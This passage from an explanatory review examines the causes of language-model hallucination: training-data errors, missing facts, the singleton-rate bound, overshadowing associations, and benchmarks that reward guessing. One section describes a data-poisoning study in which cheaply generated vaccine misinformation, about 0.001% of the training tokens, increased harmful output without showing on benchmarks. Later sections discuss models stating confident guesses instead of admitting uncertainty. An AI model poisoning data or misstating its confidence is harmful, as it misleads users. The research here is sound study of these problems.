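Falsehoods seem to persist when the model can predict them. Krestnikov tested this more directly with a *learnable selector*, a clue in the problem that determines which wrong answer the corpus gives. The wrong product was off by one of ten fixed amounts, chosen by the last digit of a number in the problem. Someone who skimmed the corpus would see varied mistakes, but a model could learn the pattern.

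A model with 474 million parameters was correct on 54.9% of new problems when the errors were truly random, 49.9% when they followed one simple rule, and 43.4% with the learnable selector. The share was about 49% when the clue was the sum of two or three digits, which is harder to learn. In models of up to 3.08 billion parameters, the share was still highest with random errors, lower with a single rule and lowest with the learnable selector.

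The 43.4% figure probably doesn't show that the model preferred the falsehood. In a direct comparison with the wrong answer that the clue pointed to, the correct answer still held about 64% of the probability. Together, the two figures imply that roughly 24% went to that wrong answer and 32% to other wrong answers. The model may simply have been less sure of its arithmetic. Krestnikov could not separate this explanation from a preference for the falsehood, partly because the random and learnable corpora contained different problems.

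One false rule was an exception to the main result. It changed only the first multiplication in a solution and left the later steps correct. The correct solution scored 55.6% against it at 86 million parameters, and higher in smaller models. Krestnikov has no explanation for this, so it is unclear which properties a false rule needs to do as well as the correct one.

The main result also held in a test on ordinary text. Krestnikov replaced names in Wikipedia paragraphs consistently, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". After training on an even mixture of true and altered paragraphs, models gave the true version the higher probability in only 46% to 49% of comparisons.

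### Withdrawn claims and the limits of scale

An earlier version of Krestnikov's paper made the more ambitious argument that training might favour the truth because it takes less information to store. A model can learn a true rule once and apply it everywhere, but it has to memorise random errors one by one. The preference for truth should therefore grow as the false system gets more complicated. Two experiments seemed to confirm this, but neither held up under closer examination.

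The first experiment divided the errors among several false rules. The correct solution beat a wrong one in 47% of comparisons with one false rule and in 79% with two. This increase came from comparing the correct solution with only one wrong solution at a time. If the correct solution has a probability of 0.5 and two wrong solutions have 0.25 each, the correct one wins every comparison, even though the wrong solutions together are equally probable. When Krestnikov counted all the wrong solutions together, the correct share was 47.9% with one rule and 47.8% with two.

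In the second experiment, the false rule needed a stored table of between 1 and 64 numbers. When the correct solution was compared with only the wrong solution in the corpus, the correct share at 86 million parameters rose from 55.6% to 71.8% as the table grew. When it was compared with every wrong solution that the table could produce, the share fell from 55.6% to 51.3%. The first figure rose because the model couldn't predict which wrong number came next and spread its probability over all of them, not because it had become more truthful.

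Krestnikov therefore withdrew the claim that falsehoods do worse the more complicated they are. Krestnikov also withdrew the claims that consistent errors do worse than chance, which was an effect of text length, and that the preference for truth appears at every model size.

Other studies that compare a true statement with one false alternative can have the same problem. The formality experiments by Li and colleagues avoid it, because every fact about an invented person had exactly two versions.

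The remaining effect is modest and was found in small models. Below 86 million parameters, it appears with one of the two main corpora but not the other. A 413-million-parameter model with the older GPT-2 design barely showed it, at 51.2%. Models with more than a billion parameters were trained twice per condition, and each run stopped before covering half of the training text. Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models.

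The restriction to mathematics may matter even more. True solutions to equations follow a shared rule that the model can learn, while random errors do not. The opening year of a lighthouse follows no rule, whether the stated year is right or wrong. If the nine-point advantage comes from the regularity of true answers, there is little reason to expect it for names and dates, the facts people most often complain about.

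### Popular misconceptions

The best-known evidence from real web text comes from *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021). Its 817 questions cover subjects such as health, law, finance and conspiracy theories, and some people answer them wrongly because of a false belief.

The TruthfulQA paper distinguishes two reasons for a model's false answers. The first is that the model has not learned a task well enough. For example, GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, gave 14,812 as the product of 1241 and 123, when the correct result is 152,643. The second is that some false answers, called *imitative falsehoods*, are likely continuations in the model's training text. More training should cure the first problem but could make the second worse.

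The largest GPT-3, given a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, did best. It avoided false statements on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Its answers to the other 42% were informative and false. Lin and colleagues used greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at each step, so random sampling can't explain these errors.

Larger models were generally less truthful. In the GPT-Neo/J family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than one sixty times smaller. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. The smallest, which hadn't learned the superstition well enough to repeat it, gave a true but unhelpful answer about glass reflecting light.

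There is another possible explanation. Lin and colleagues wrote the questions with GPT-3 as the target and, for about half of the set, discarded those that it consistently answered correctly. They might have selected for odd wording that confuses models. Three findings count against this:

- The GPT-Neo/J models, which played no part in selecting the questions, showed the same trend with size.
- When the researchers changed one to three words to turn each question into ordinary trivia, larger models did better than smaller ones.
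- Paraphrasing the questions made little difference to the scores.

This evidence is good but indirect, since it comes from the models' answers, not a search of their training text. It also doesn't separate the effect of consistent error from that of contradiction. Some web pages repeat the mirror superstition and others debunk it, so the models had probably seen both. A question such as "What happens if you smash a mirror?" may also resemble pages about the superstition more than it resembles a physics textbook. In that case a model could repeat the myth even if it weren't the more common answer overall.

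GPT-3's 58% on TruthfulQA is no guide to current assistants, because GPT-3 is many generations old and Lin and colleagues expected fine-tuning to improve truthfulness more than making models larger would. But the underlying problem remains. *Generative AI and health misinformation*, a recent review, describes models that repeat familiar stories about vaccines and alternative cancer treatments. The models often add causal explanations and scientific-sounding language, which can make the stories more persuasive than the claims alone.

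### A small dose of medical misinformation

TruthfulQA tested finished models, so it couldn't show the effect of changing their training text. Alber and colleagues tested this in a 2025 paper in *Nature Medicine*. They added AI-generated medical misinformation to the Pile, a large public training dataset, and compared models trained on the altered version with models trained on the original.

Tangermann's *Poison the AI Well* quotes the main result of a study in which researchers replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with vaccine misinformation. Harmful content in the model's output increased by 4.8 percent. The misinformation consisted of 2,000 articles, which cost five dollars to generate.

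The corrupted models did as well as clean ones on standard medical benchmarks. NYU Langone, where the team works, also reports that the most popular open-source benchmarks failed to detect them. A test that covers all of medicine probably contains few questions on the subject an attacker chose.

Tangermann's claim that "the entire thing falls apart" at this dose is hard to reconcile with an increase of 4.8 percent and unchanged benchmark scores. But a tiny amount of false text can have a large influence on a narrow topic, because frequency matching applies to each question separately. The share of false text within the topic probably matters more than its share of the whole dataset. If 20 million of the 100 billion tokens were about vaccines, one million false tokens would be 0.001% of the dataset but 5% of the text on vaccines.

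The experiment is the clearest evidence here that adding false text to a realistic training set leads to more bad answers. But it measured medical harm, which isn't quite the same as factual error. It also doesn't separate the effects of falsehood from those of contradiction, since the Pile already contained medical research that presumably disagreed with the planted articles. And 2,000 articles supporting the same cause are likely to be more consistent with one another than ordinary mistakes are.

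False text also gets into training data without an attacker, for example when developers use a model to write additional documents. In *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025), another language model judged random samples of 10,000 such documents and found factual errors in 15.1% of those from a smaller-scale version of the method and 8.7% of those from a larger-scale one. Both rates were higher than the rate for real text. The errors included invented football transfers and wrong company locations.

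These are error rates for training documents, and the effect on a model's answers would depend on whether the documents repeat the same mistakes. A generator that makes up a different transfer each time produces random errors, but if it repeats one mistake in thousands of documents, the next model is likely to learn it.

### What garbled text does to training

Garbled text is the easiest kind of bad data to study because researchers can generate it randomly. It does little damage in some experiments and a lot in others.

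In *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained models the size of the original small GPT-2 on web text mixed with random tokens. The loss on clean text rose by 0.2% when 5% of the data was noise and by about 1% when 20% was noise. Average accuracy on four text-classification tasks was 71.2% without noise and 71.3% with 20% noise.

Ru and colleagues explain this by noting that normal text never starts like a string of random tokens, so a model can learn separate predictions for gibberish and for everything else, with little interference between them. But a false statement can start exactly like a true one. "The lighthouse opened in" looks the same whether a true or a false year follows, so the model has to split probability between the two.

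Guo, Peng and colleagues (2026) found greater harm in *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data*. They replaced some of the training sequences with random tokens and tested how well the models predicted the last word of a passage. They measured this by *perplexity*, roughly the number of equally likely options for the word, so lower is better.

| Share of sequences replaced | 160 million parameters | 1 billion parameters |
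|---|---|---|
| 0% | 405 | 114 |
| 10% | 405 | 142 |
| 15% | – | 160 |
| 30% | 489 | – |
| 50% | 797 | – |

Some of this damage must come from the loss of clean text, because each garbled sequence replaced a real one. When half the sequences were garbled, the model trained on only half as much clean text. Ru and colleagues made about twenty passes over their 8 billion tokens, though, so losing a few repetitions of each document probably did little harm.

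The damage also seems avoidable. Guo and colleagues gave the larger model a short warm-up on artificial sequences with a learnable structure before the noisy training. After training with 15% noise, it had a perplexity of 94, better than the 114 of a model trained on clean text without the warm-up.

Noise can also make training fail. Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, inserted random tokens into clean documents and looked for runs in which the loss rose sharply and stayed high. No run on clean data failed this way. Failures became more common as the share of noise increased, and deep models were particularly vulnerable. One 35-layer model failed in 15% of runs when 5% of its training tokens were noise.

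Ru and colleagues saw no such failures, but they used a different kind of noise. They drew random tokens from the whole vocabulary, while the most harmful noise in the later study used only five different tokens. Real garbled text may be closer to the five-token noise, since strings such as hash codes use few distinct characters. Either way, a failed training run is an unlikely source of hallucinations, because developers would notice it long before release.

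These three studies measured loss, stability, word prediction, text classification and, in one case, physical common sense, but none asked the models factual questions. A higher loss generally makes factual errors more likely, but it can't be used to tell how many there are or what kind. Guo and colleagues cite the result most closely related to facts, Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that noisy data can reduce the amount of knowledge a model stores by a factor of up to 20.

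### Which bad data makes a model confidently wrong

Consistent errors in the training data are the best explanation for a model that repeats the same falsehood with high probability. A falsehood that no document disputes can take nearly all of the probability, so the model gives the same wrong answer in every sample, and greedy decoding does not remove the error. Adding a few correct documents would make the model's answers vary. Contradictory data is an improvement in this situation because the variation can warn the user that the answer is unreliable.

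A consistent error in the training text can also produce falsehoods that nobody wrote. For example, a model that has learned that a(b + c) equals ab + c can apply the rule to problems it has never seen and give wrong answers.

Random errors mainly reduce accuracy. They move probability from the right answer to many wrong ones, so sampled answers are wrong in many different ways, while the greedy answer is often still correct. Garbled text probably reduces the number of facts a model learns from the same amount of training, but it doesn't make any particular falsehood more likely. A model that never learned when the lighthouse opened may still name a year.

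## How a model invents facts when its data contain no contradiction

Suppose that every web page about lighthouses is accurate and no two pages disagree, but none of them mentions one small lighthouse. If a model trained on these pages gives a wrong opening year for that lighthouse, it has invented the year, because the pages contain no false or conflicting dates that could explain the error.

Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on how often base models make errors of this kind. The bound depends on how many facts the training text states only once. The proof covers only pretraining, so it doesn't rely on the paper's argument about tests that reward guessing.

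### From judging answers to producing them

The proof starts with a task that is easier than answering questions. A classifier has to label statements as valid or invalid, where half are true statements from the training distribution and half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. Kalai and colleagues call this the *Is-It-Valid* problem. Any language model can serve as the classifier, because it gives every statement a probability. If there are |E| plausible falsehoods, the classifier accepts a statement when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E| and rejects it otherwise.

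Each kind of mistake that the classifier makes corresponds to errors that the model generates.

- *Accepting a falsehood.* The model gives this statement a probability above 1/|E|. If the classifier accepts 5% of all the falsehoods, their probabilities add up to more than 5%, so the model generates them at least that often.
- *Rejecting a truth.* Suppose that 20% of the training text consists of true statements that the model places below the threshold. If the model is calibrated, about 20% of its own output also falls below the threshold. True statements can't fill much of that 20%, because there are few of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. Nearly all of it must therefore be false.

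Truths and falsehoods each make up half of the collection, so a classifier that makes both mistakes at these rates mislabels 12.5% of the statements. The model's error rate is about twice that, 25%. In general,

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ,

where |V| is the number of valid statements and δ is the miscalibration, the gap between the share of the training text and the share of the model's output that lie above the threshold.

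The same reasoning applies to questions. Suppose 80% of questions are about people whose birthdays the model has learned, and 20% are about people absent from its training data. For the second group, the best the model can do is give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364. The classifier then rejects every date for these people, including the true one. It misclassifies 20% of the true statements, or 10% of the whole collection, and doubling this gives an error rate of about 20%. Counting the errors directly gives about the same rate, since the model guesses on 20% of the questions and a guess is wrong 364 times out of 365.

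### What the singleton rate estimates

The singleton rate estimates how often birthdays missing from the training set will come up. The method comes from Alan Turing, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. A singleton is a training example whose question no other example answers. An example removed at random from the training set can stand in for the next question, and the chance that the remaining examples don't answer it is the share of singletons. If 20 million out of 100 million examples are singletons, about 20% of further questions from the same source will be new to the model.

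Singletons, the facts that appear only once in the training text, matter because a text with many of them probably leaves out many similar facts altogether. The model doesn't necessarily get the singletons themselves wrong, since it may remember a birthday from a single obituary.

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, first used this estimate to derive a minimum rate of hallucination, for a model that generates statements without a question. The 2025 theorem adds questions and the answer "I don't know". It assumes that each question has one right answer, which is random and independent of the answers to all other questions, so that knowing one person's birthday doesn't help with anyone else's. The training text contains only right answers and "I don't know". Under these assumptions, any training method produces a model that satisfies the following bound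 with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

The table explains each term and works it out for birthdays, with a singleton rate of 0.20 and 100 million training examples.

| Term | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| sr | The singleton rate | 0.20 |
| 2/min\|E_c\| | A correction for questions with few wrong answers. The 2 counts the valid replies (the right date and "I don't know"), and min\|E_c\| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question | 2/364 = 0.0055 |
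| (35 + 6 ln N)/√N | A margin for chance, since the singleton rate of N examples is only an estimate | 145.5/10,000 = 0.0146 |
| δ | Miscalibration | Small after pretraining |

The model's error rate is therefore at least 0.20 − 0.0055 − 0.0146, or about 0.18, minus δ. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model exists whose error rate is at most sr − sr/(max|E_c| + 1) + 13/√N, or 0.201 here, so no proof could raise the minimum much.

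The bound is much weaker for small datasets. With one million examples, the margin for chance grows to 0.118 and the guaranteed error rate falls to about 0.08. With 10,000 examples, the margin is 0.90, so the theorem guarantees nothing. It also guarantees nothing for true-or-false questions, which have only one wrong answer, because the correction alone is 2.

A model can therefore hallucinate even when its training data contain no contradictions. A calibrated base model would still invent people's birthdays if a developer removed every contradiction and falsehood from its corpus.

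Contradictions can still contribute to errors. The theorem sets a minimum error rate for clean data, and real data can push the rate above it. By the earlier estimate, Wikipedia's rate of contradiction would produce errors on roughly 1.7% of facts, against 20% from missing facts in this example. The 20% is assumed rather than measured from a real corpus, so the comparison only suggests that contradiction is the smaller problem.

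### Calibration and the option to say nothing

Some models never make errors. Examples include a model that always answers "I don't know" and one that recites a random document from an error-free training set. Kalai and colleagues add a third example, a database of questions and answers combined with a calculator, which replies "I don't know" to everything else. These models are consistent with the theorem because all of them are badly calibrated.

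If the model that guesses on 20% of birthday questions output "I don't know" for those questions instead, its error rate would fall from about 20% to zero. All of its output would then lie above the threshold, compared with only 80% of the training text, so δ would rise from about zero to 0.20. The bound would still hold, but it would now allow an error rate of zero.

A base model is unlikely to make this change by itself. It learns to imitate its training text, and people who write about someone's birthday usually know the date. Kalai and Vempala make a similar point about prompts with a false premise, such as a list of fifteen elves who never existed. A writer who had started such a list would rarely stop to admit having no idea, so the model has seen few examples of this.

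δ should be small because cross-entropy training removes this kind of miscalibration. If a model puts too little probability above the threshold, multiplying all the probabilities above it by a number slightly greater than 1, then rescaling all probabilities to sum to 1, would lower the loss. Kalai and colleagues show that the slope of the loss with respect to this multiplier has magnitude δ. A model with a large δ has therefore not reached a minimum of the loss, provided that its parameters allow this adjustment.

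The calibration requirement is modest. It concerns a single threshold, and even a model that gives every possible statement the same probability meets it. There is also some evidence that real base models are calibrated. The base version of GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and became less so after reinforcement learning. Kalai and his coauthors therefore describe hallucination as inevitable only for base models.

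Giving up calibration isn't enough to prevent hallucination, however. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, define a model's innovation rate as the probability that it produces a statement absent from its training data. They keep the assumptions that few unseen statements are true and that nothing distinguishes the true ones from the false ones. If one unseen statement in a thousand is true, a model with an innovation rate of 30% will on average produce falsehoods at least 29.97% of the time, whether or not it is calibrated. Miscalibration helps only if it leads the model to make fewer new statements, as abstaining does.

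Das and Srivastava also tested this on simple word-sequence models trained on 2,350 customer reviews. The innovation rate closely tracked the hallucination rate, but they counted an output as a hallucination if it couldn't pass as a review. This criterion tests whether the text makes sense and is a poor measure of factual accuracy.

### Facts that follow a pattern

The theorem applies to what Kalai and Vempala call *arbitrary* facts. Their example is a post saying that someone ate a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. Nobody can work out from other posts whether this is true. *Systematic* facts, such as 572 being smaller than 120,523, follow from rules that a model can learn, so there is no statistical reason for it to get unseen ones wrong.

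Many facts are partly predictable. A person's surname is a clue to their birthplace, and a chemist can guess better than chance which untested compounds are stable. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, change the theory to allow for this. They divide unseen statements into a small frontier of plausible candidates and a much larger set of arbitrary ones. On the frontier, a model will on average make one discovery for every hallucination if half of the candidates are true, and nine if nine in ten are true.

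In experiments that varied the share of training facts appearing only once, models trained to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences consistently made more correct discoveries when that share was higher. The test answers dated from after the models' knowledge cutoffs. The share of facts seen once predicts invented birthdays, but it can also predict correct guesses when the subject has enough structure. For names and dates, which have little structure, the original theorem is probably a good approximation.

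The theory also does not easily explain invented publications, one of the best-known kinds of hallucination. Authors advertise their work, and even a paper that nobody cites usually appears in several indexes and on a few web pages. Kalai and Vempala therefore conclude that inventing references to published articles is not statistically necessary, but models still do it. When Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama for the title of Kalai's 2001 dissertation, the models gave three different titles and years, all of them wrong.

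Many of these errors must have a cause other than missing text. Kalai and Vempala mention a model's limited capacity as one possibility. Another is that a model needs to see a fact many times before it can recall it. In the Russian part of *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, recall was close to perfect for facts whose subject and object appeared together in more than a thousand documents. If a real model can still get less frequent facts wrong, the singleton rate will understate how much it invents.

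### Experiments with true statements only

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the predicted relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared. They used true statements about films, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. They trained *bigram models*, which choose each entry based only on the one before it, on 10,000 of these statements. Each model then generated 10,000 new statements.

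As the share of facts that appeared once (the singleton rate) rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly in a straight line from about 0% to about 50%. The hallucination rate was therefore about half the singleton rate, which is consistent with the theorem because the theorem subtracts miscalibration from the singleton rate, and miscalibration also rose.

A bigram model can also get a film's year wrong when that year is in its training data. After the genre "drama", it can choose the year of any drama in the data, because it no longer has the film's title. These mistakes combine parts of true statements and come partly from the model's short memory, which Kalai and colleagues treat as a separate cause of error. For example, a model that uses only the last two words can't tell whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow "She lost it and was completely out of", so it must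 be wrong at least half the time across the "she" and "he" versions of the sentence.

Miao and Kearns found more convincing evidence of the same relationship in transformers. They generated 10,000 biographies of fictional people and fine-tuned two sizes each of T5 and GPT-2 on samples in which between 15.5% and 99.8% of the facts appeared only once. The models hallucinated less and learned faster when fewer of the facts appeared only once.

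They also tried to reduce hallucination by making the models less calibrated. In the smaller T5 model, they repeated 5% of the training examples ten times during the last third of training. The hallucination rate fell by roughly 40%, and accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same. In the GPT-2 models, late repetition increased hallucination, while repetition at the start of training reduced it by 8% to 10%.

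Miao and Kearns propose that repetition concentrates probability on facts the model has learned well, so it generates uncertain ones less often. That would lower the hallucination rate when a model writes biographies of its own choice, which is what they measured, but it would be much less useful to someone who asks about a particular person. They also warn that a model may start to produce the repeated facts unprompted.

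The direction of the miscalibration also matters. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reuses the bigram experiment to study differential privacy, a training method that limits how much a model can learn from any single example. Differential privacy also makes a model less calibrated, but it increases hallucination. A large δ removes the theorem's guarantee of errors but doesn't make a model accurate.

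### When invention starts during training

In the theorem, a model with no training data about a person spreads its probability as widely as that lack of data warrants. Real networks seem to do worse. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained a small, 44-million-parameter transformer on biographies of fictional people (64,000 by default). Each person had a fixed birth date, birthplace, university, major, company and place of residence, so the data contained no contradictions. They varied the wording of the biographies and tested the model on sentences that weren't in the training data, to make sure it had learned the facts and not just the text.

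Learning went through three phases:

1. The model quickly learned how common each birthplace, university and so on was in the whole population.
2. Its performance then stayed level for a long time, at what an ideal model could achieve without knowing anything about individuals. The more people there were in the data, the longer this plateau lasted.
3. Finally, it began to connect particular people with their own facts.

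Zucchet and colleagues also tested the model on 16,000 people who weren't in the training data. The best it can do for these strangers is predict the general frequency of each answer, so a loss above the plateau's means that it is too confident in wrong answers. The loss on strangers rose above that level soon after the plateau ended, just as the model was starting to recall the people it had trained on. The model had been spreading probability over many possible birthplaces for a stranger, but it now gave particular wrong places far more than it should have.

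The two abilities may appear together because of the connections the network builds during the plateau, which carry information from a name to the place where it predicts a fact. Once these connections work, they can also carry information from an unfamiliar name, and may retrieve something that belongs to a similar name. Zucchet and colleagues suggest studying which familiar people influence the answers about unfamiliar ones, but haven't done so yet.

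On average, the model was still less confident about people absent from its training data than about people in it, with a lower probability for its top answer and higher entropy. Its probabilities therefore gave some indication that an answer was invented, although a confident invention about someone absent from the data could look the same as a poorly learned fact about someone in it.

A model can lose old facts even when the new ones don't contradict them. Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned their model on new people, whose facts contradicted nothing, and its recall of the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in some of the old biographies only partly prevented this. The result is hard to reconcile with the experiment by Clemente and colleagues, in which contradictory facts damaged the models' other knowledge but new facts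 without conflicts did almost no harm.

### Ignorance and conflict compared

A model that has never seen someone's birthday and a model that has seen two different birthdays may both give a wrong date. Their probabilities should look very different:

| | Unknown birthday | Two attested birthdays, 60–40 |
|---|---|---|
| Dates with substantial probability | None | 2 |
| Entropy | 8.5 bits | 0.97 bits |
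| Chance that three samples give three different dates | 99% | 0% |
| Chance that a sample is right | 0.3% | 60% or 40%, if one date is right |
| Where a wrong date comes from | Usually no document about this person | A document about this person |

The first column assumes that all 365 dates are equally likely, which gives an entropy of log₂ 365 = 8.5 bits. The three different birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave fit this column, but one was 1 January, which suggests that the real spread wasn't perfectly even. A model that has learned which dates are common in text will give them more often, even for a person it doesn't know about, and the overconfidence that Zucchet and colleagues found would narrow the spread further.

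High entropy over many answers is therefore good evidence that the model has not learned the answer. Low entropy is harder to interpret, because a split between two answers can arise even when the training documents agree.

### When a common association outweighs a rarer truth

*Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (Sun, Gai and colleagues, 2025) describes how a model can invent a fact without contradictory data. One of its prompts is about a successful singer born in New York whose name starts with "El". Elvis Crespo fits this description, but models tend to answer Elton John, who was born in England. Elton John fits the rest of the description, and far more text mentions him.

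The explanation treats a prompt as a collection of *subsequences*, sets of tokens that appear in the same order but not necessarily next to each other. Each subsequence has an association with each possible answer, with a strength of

Ψ = ln( P(answer, when the prompt contains the subsequence) / P(answer overall) ).

A strength of 2 means that the subsequence makes the answer e², or about 7.4, times as likely. If the subsequences act independently, their strengths add up, and the answer with the highest total wins. The following numbers are invented for illustration and assume that both names are equally common overall:

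| Part of the prompt | Elton John | Elvis Crespo |
|---|---|---|
| "successful singer" and "El" | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| "born in New York" | −0.5 | 2.0 |
| Total | 3.5 | 3.0 |

The difference of 0.5 makes Elton John e^0.5, or 1.65, times as likely as Elvis Crespo. If no other name gets any probability, the split is 62% to 38%. This is nearly the same as the 60–40 split over the singer's birth year, but here no document has to be wrong or contradict another. The documents answer different questions, and the model gives too little weight to the part of the prompt that separates them.

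Irrelevant details can also make an answer more likely. Adding the sentence "He never watched the Lion King" made the model more likely to name Elton John, presumably because he composed songs for that film. The sentence is no evidence that the singer is Elton John, but the film's title often appears near his name.

Training makes this worse, because models learn common associations first. Sun and colleagues show that, in a simplified transformer, the size of the training signal for an association is limited by how often the subsequence occurs and by how far the model's prediction is from the proportions in the data. A rare association therefore produces only a weak signal, even when the model gets it badly wrong.

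One method for finding which part of a prompt triggers a given hallucination replaces random tokens with similar ones, generates hundreds of variants, and searches for the subsequence that most increases the chance of the false answer. To test the method, researchers put this subsequence into unrelated text. When the subsequence was half as long as the original prompt, the same hallucination returned in 42.5% of cases for a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model and 46.5% for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The best of the standard methods for finding influential words reached 27.5% and 19.8%.

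In one example, GPT-4o was given a link to a preprint and asked to summarise it, but instead described the famous paper that introduced the Adam training algorithm. It named the same paper when fragments of the link appeared in gibberish or after a sentence about a cat jumping over the moon.

Olmo's training corpus, Dolma, is public, so the researchers could compare the model with its data. For each trigger, they searched about 400 million documents and calculated what share of the documents containing the trigger also contained the hallucinated words. This share had a correlation of 0.72 with how reliably the trigger reproduced the hallucination in the model.

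The correlation is good evidence that such hallucinations reflect patterns in the training text, but weaker evidence that the text was accurate. A document counts as a match if the trigger and the false answer appear anywhere in it in the right order, even thousands of tokens apart. Some matching documents may contain both by coincidence, and others may state the falsehood. The comparison therefore can't show whether a hallucination comes from a dominant true association or from a consistent error that the model is repeating.

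Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024; not the group that wrote the survey) report in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* that models combine pieces of several facts into a false one even when the training corpus contains only true statements. In what they call *knowledge overshadowing*, a model given a question with several conditions follows the condition that was common in training and neglects a rarer one. They attribute it partly to imbalance in the data, and found it in both pretrained and fine-tuned models of many sizes.

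*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) adds a formula for the size of the effect. The hallucination rate rises with the logarithm of three quantities: how much more popular the dominant knowledge is, its relative length, and the size of the model. Each time one of these doubles, the rate therefore rises by a similar amount. The paper suggests that models generalise too far from popular patterns, and that larger models generalise more. If so, adding parameters would make these errors more common, even if it helps with facts that a smaller model couldn't store.

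Recent models still make related mistakes even when the question contains the deciding fact. Hu and colleagues also wrote 500 questions about everyday choices, each with a tempting wrong answer. In their illustration, someone wants to use a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, because text about short distances usually recommends it, although the car has to be at the car wash. A Gemini model answered 3.6% of the questions wrongly, a GPT model 8.8%, a Claude model 16.2% and a DeepSeek model 36.4%. These are errors of reasoning more than of fact, but they suggest that a common association can determine the answer even when the model has all the information it needs.

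In such cases, the right answer may be recoverable without new training data. Zhang, Li and colleagues report that a decoding method that offsets the influence of the dominant condition reduced hallucination by 11.2% to 39.4%, depending on the model and dataset. At least some of the models had therefore stored the rarer fact but did not use it. No decoding method could recover a birthday that the training text never mentioned.

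## Why an uncertain model gives a confident answer

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked three assistants what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT's answer was "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude's was the name of an investment fund and DeepSeek's was "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were wrong, and none included "I don't know".

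A model may be uncertain because its training text gave conflicting answers or none, but this does not explain why it states one answer as fact. A model split 60–40 between 1951 and 1953 could instead reply that sources differ. Models sound confident partly because they imitate writers who knew the answer. Post-training could change this, but it still leaves much of the guessing in place.

### Tests that reward guessing

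On a test that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing always scores better on average than abstaining, because an answer with probability p of being right earns an average of p points. Even a random guess at someone's birthday, with p = 1/365, earns about 0.003 points on average.

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit but may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

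Ranking models by accuracy alone can favor a model that guesses over one that declines to answer. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and was wrong more than three quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini declined many questions and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower.

A penalty for wrong answers can remove the incentive. To make guessing worthwhile only above a confidence of t, a test should deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. The average score for answering is then

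p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is zero when p = t and positive only when p is larger. The table applies this to the singer, whose birth year is 1951 with a probability of 0.6, and to a person whose birthday the model has never seen. It assumes that the model's probabilities are calibrated.

| Confidence threshold t | Penalty | Answering "1951" | Guessing a birthday | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
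| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.003 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | −0.99 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | −2.99 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −8.97 | 0 |

Without a penalty, the model should answer both questions. With a penalty of 1, it should decline the birthday question but still answer 1951. With a penalty of 3, it should decline both.

A made-up acronym does less harm than a made-up weight limit for a lift, so no single penalty for wrong answers suits every situation. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose stating the scoring rule in the question itself, so that a model can guess when guessing is harmless and otherwise decline.

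They also tested whether accuracy scores discourage a simple fix, in which a model answers each question twice, judges whether its two answers agree, and declines to answer if they don't. The table shows the results on SimpleQA. Its error figures are derived from the published scores by subtracting the score with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer from the accuracy, which gives the share of wrong answers.

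| | Right | Wrong | Right with the fix | Wrong with the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The fix removed a third to two thirds of the errors, but it also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who cares only about accuracy would reject it. When the questions stated a penalty, the fix improved all four scores.

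This shows that accuracy scores discourage one remedy, but not that they caused the guessing. Showing that would require training two otherwise identical assistants under different scoring rules, which Kalai and colleagues didn't attempt.

Another of their results supports the argument more directly. Stating a penalty of 1 in the question, without the fix, raised GPT-5's score under that penalty from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. The models must have had some information about which answers were doubtful but made little use of it by default.

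### What reinforcement learning does to calibration

Benchmarks affect models indirectly, through developers' choices, while *reinforcement learning*, a common part of post-training, affects them more directly. The model generates answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else, "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer.

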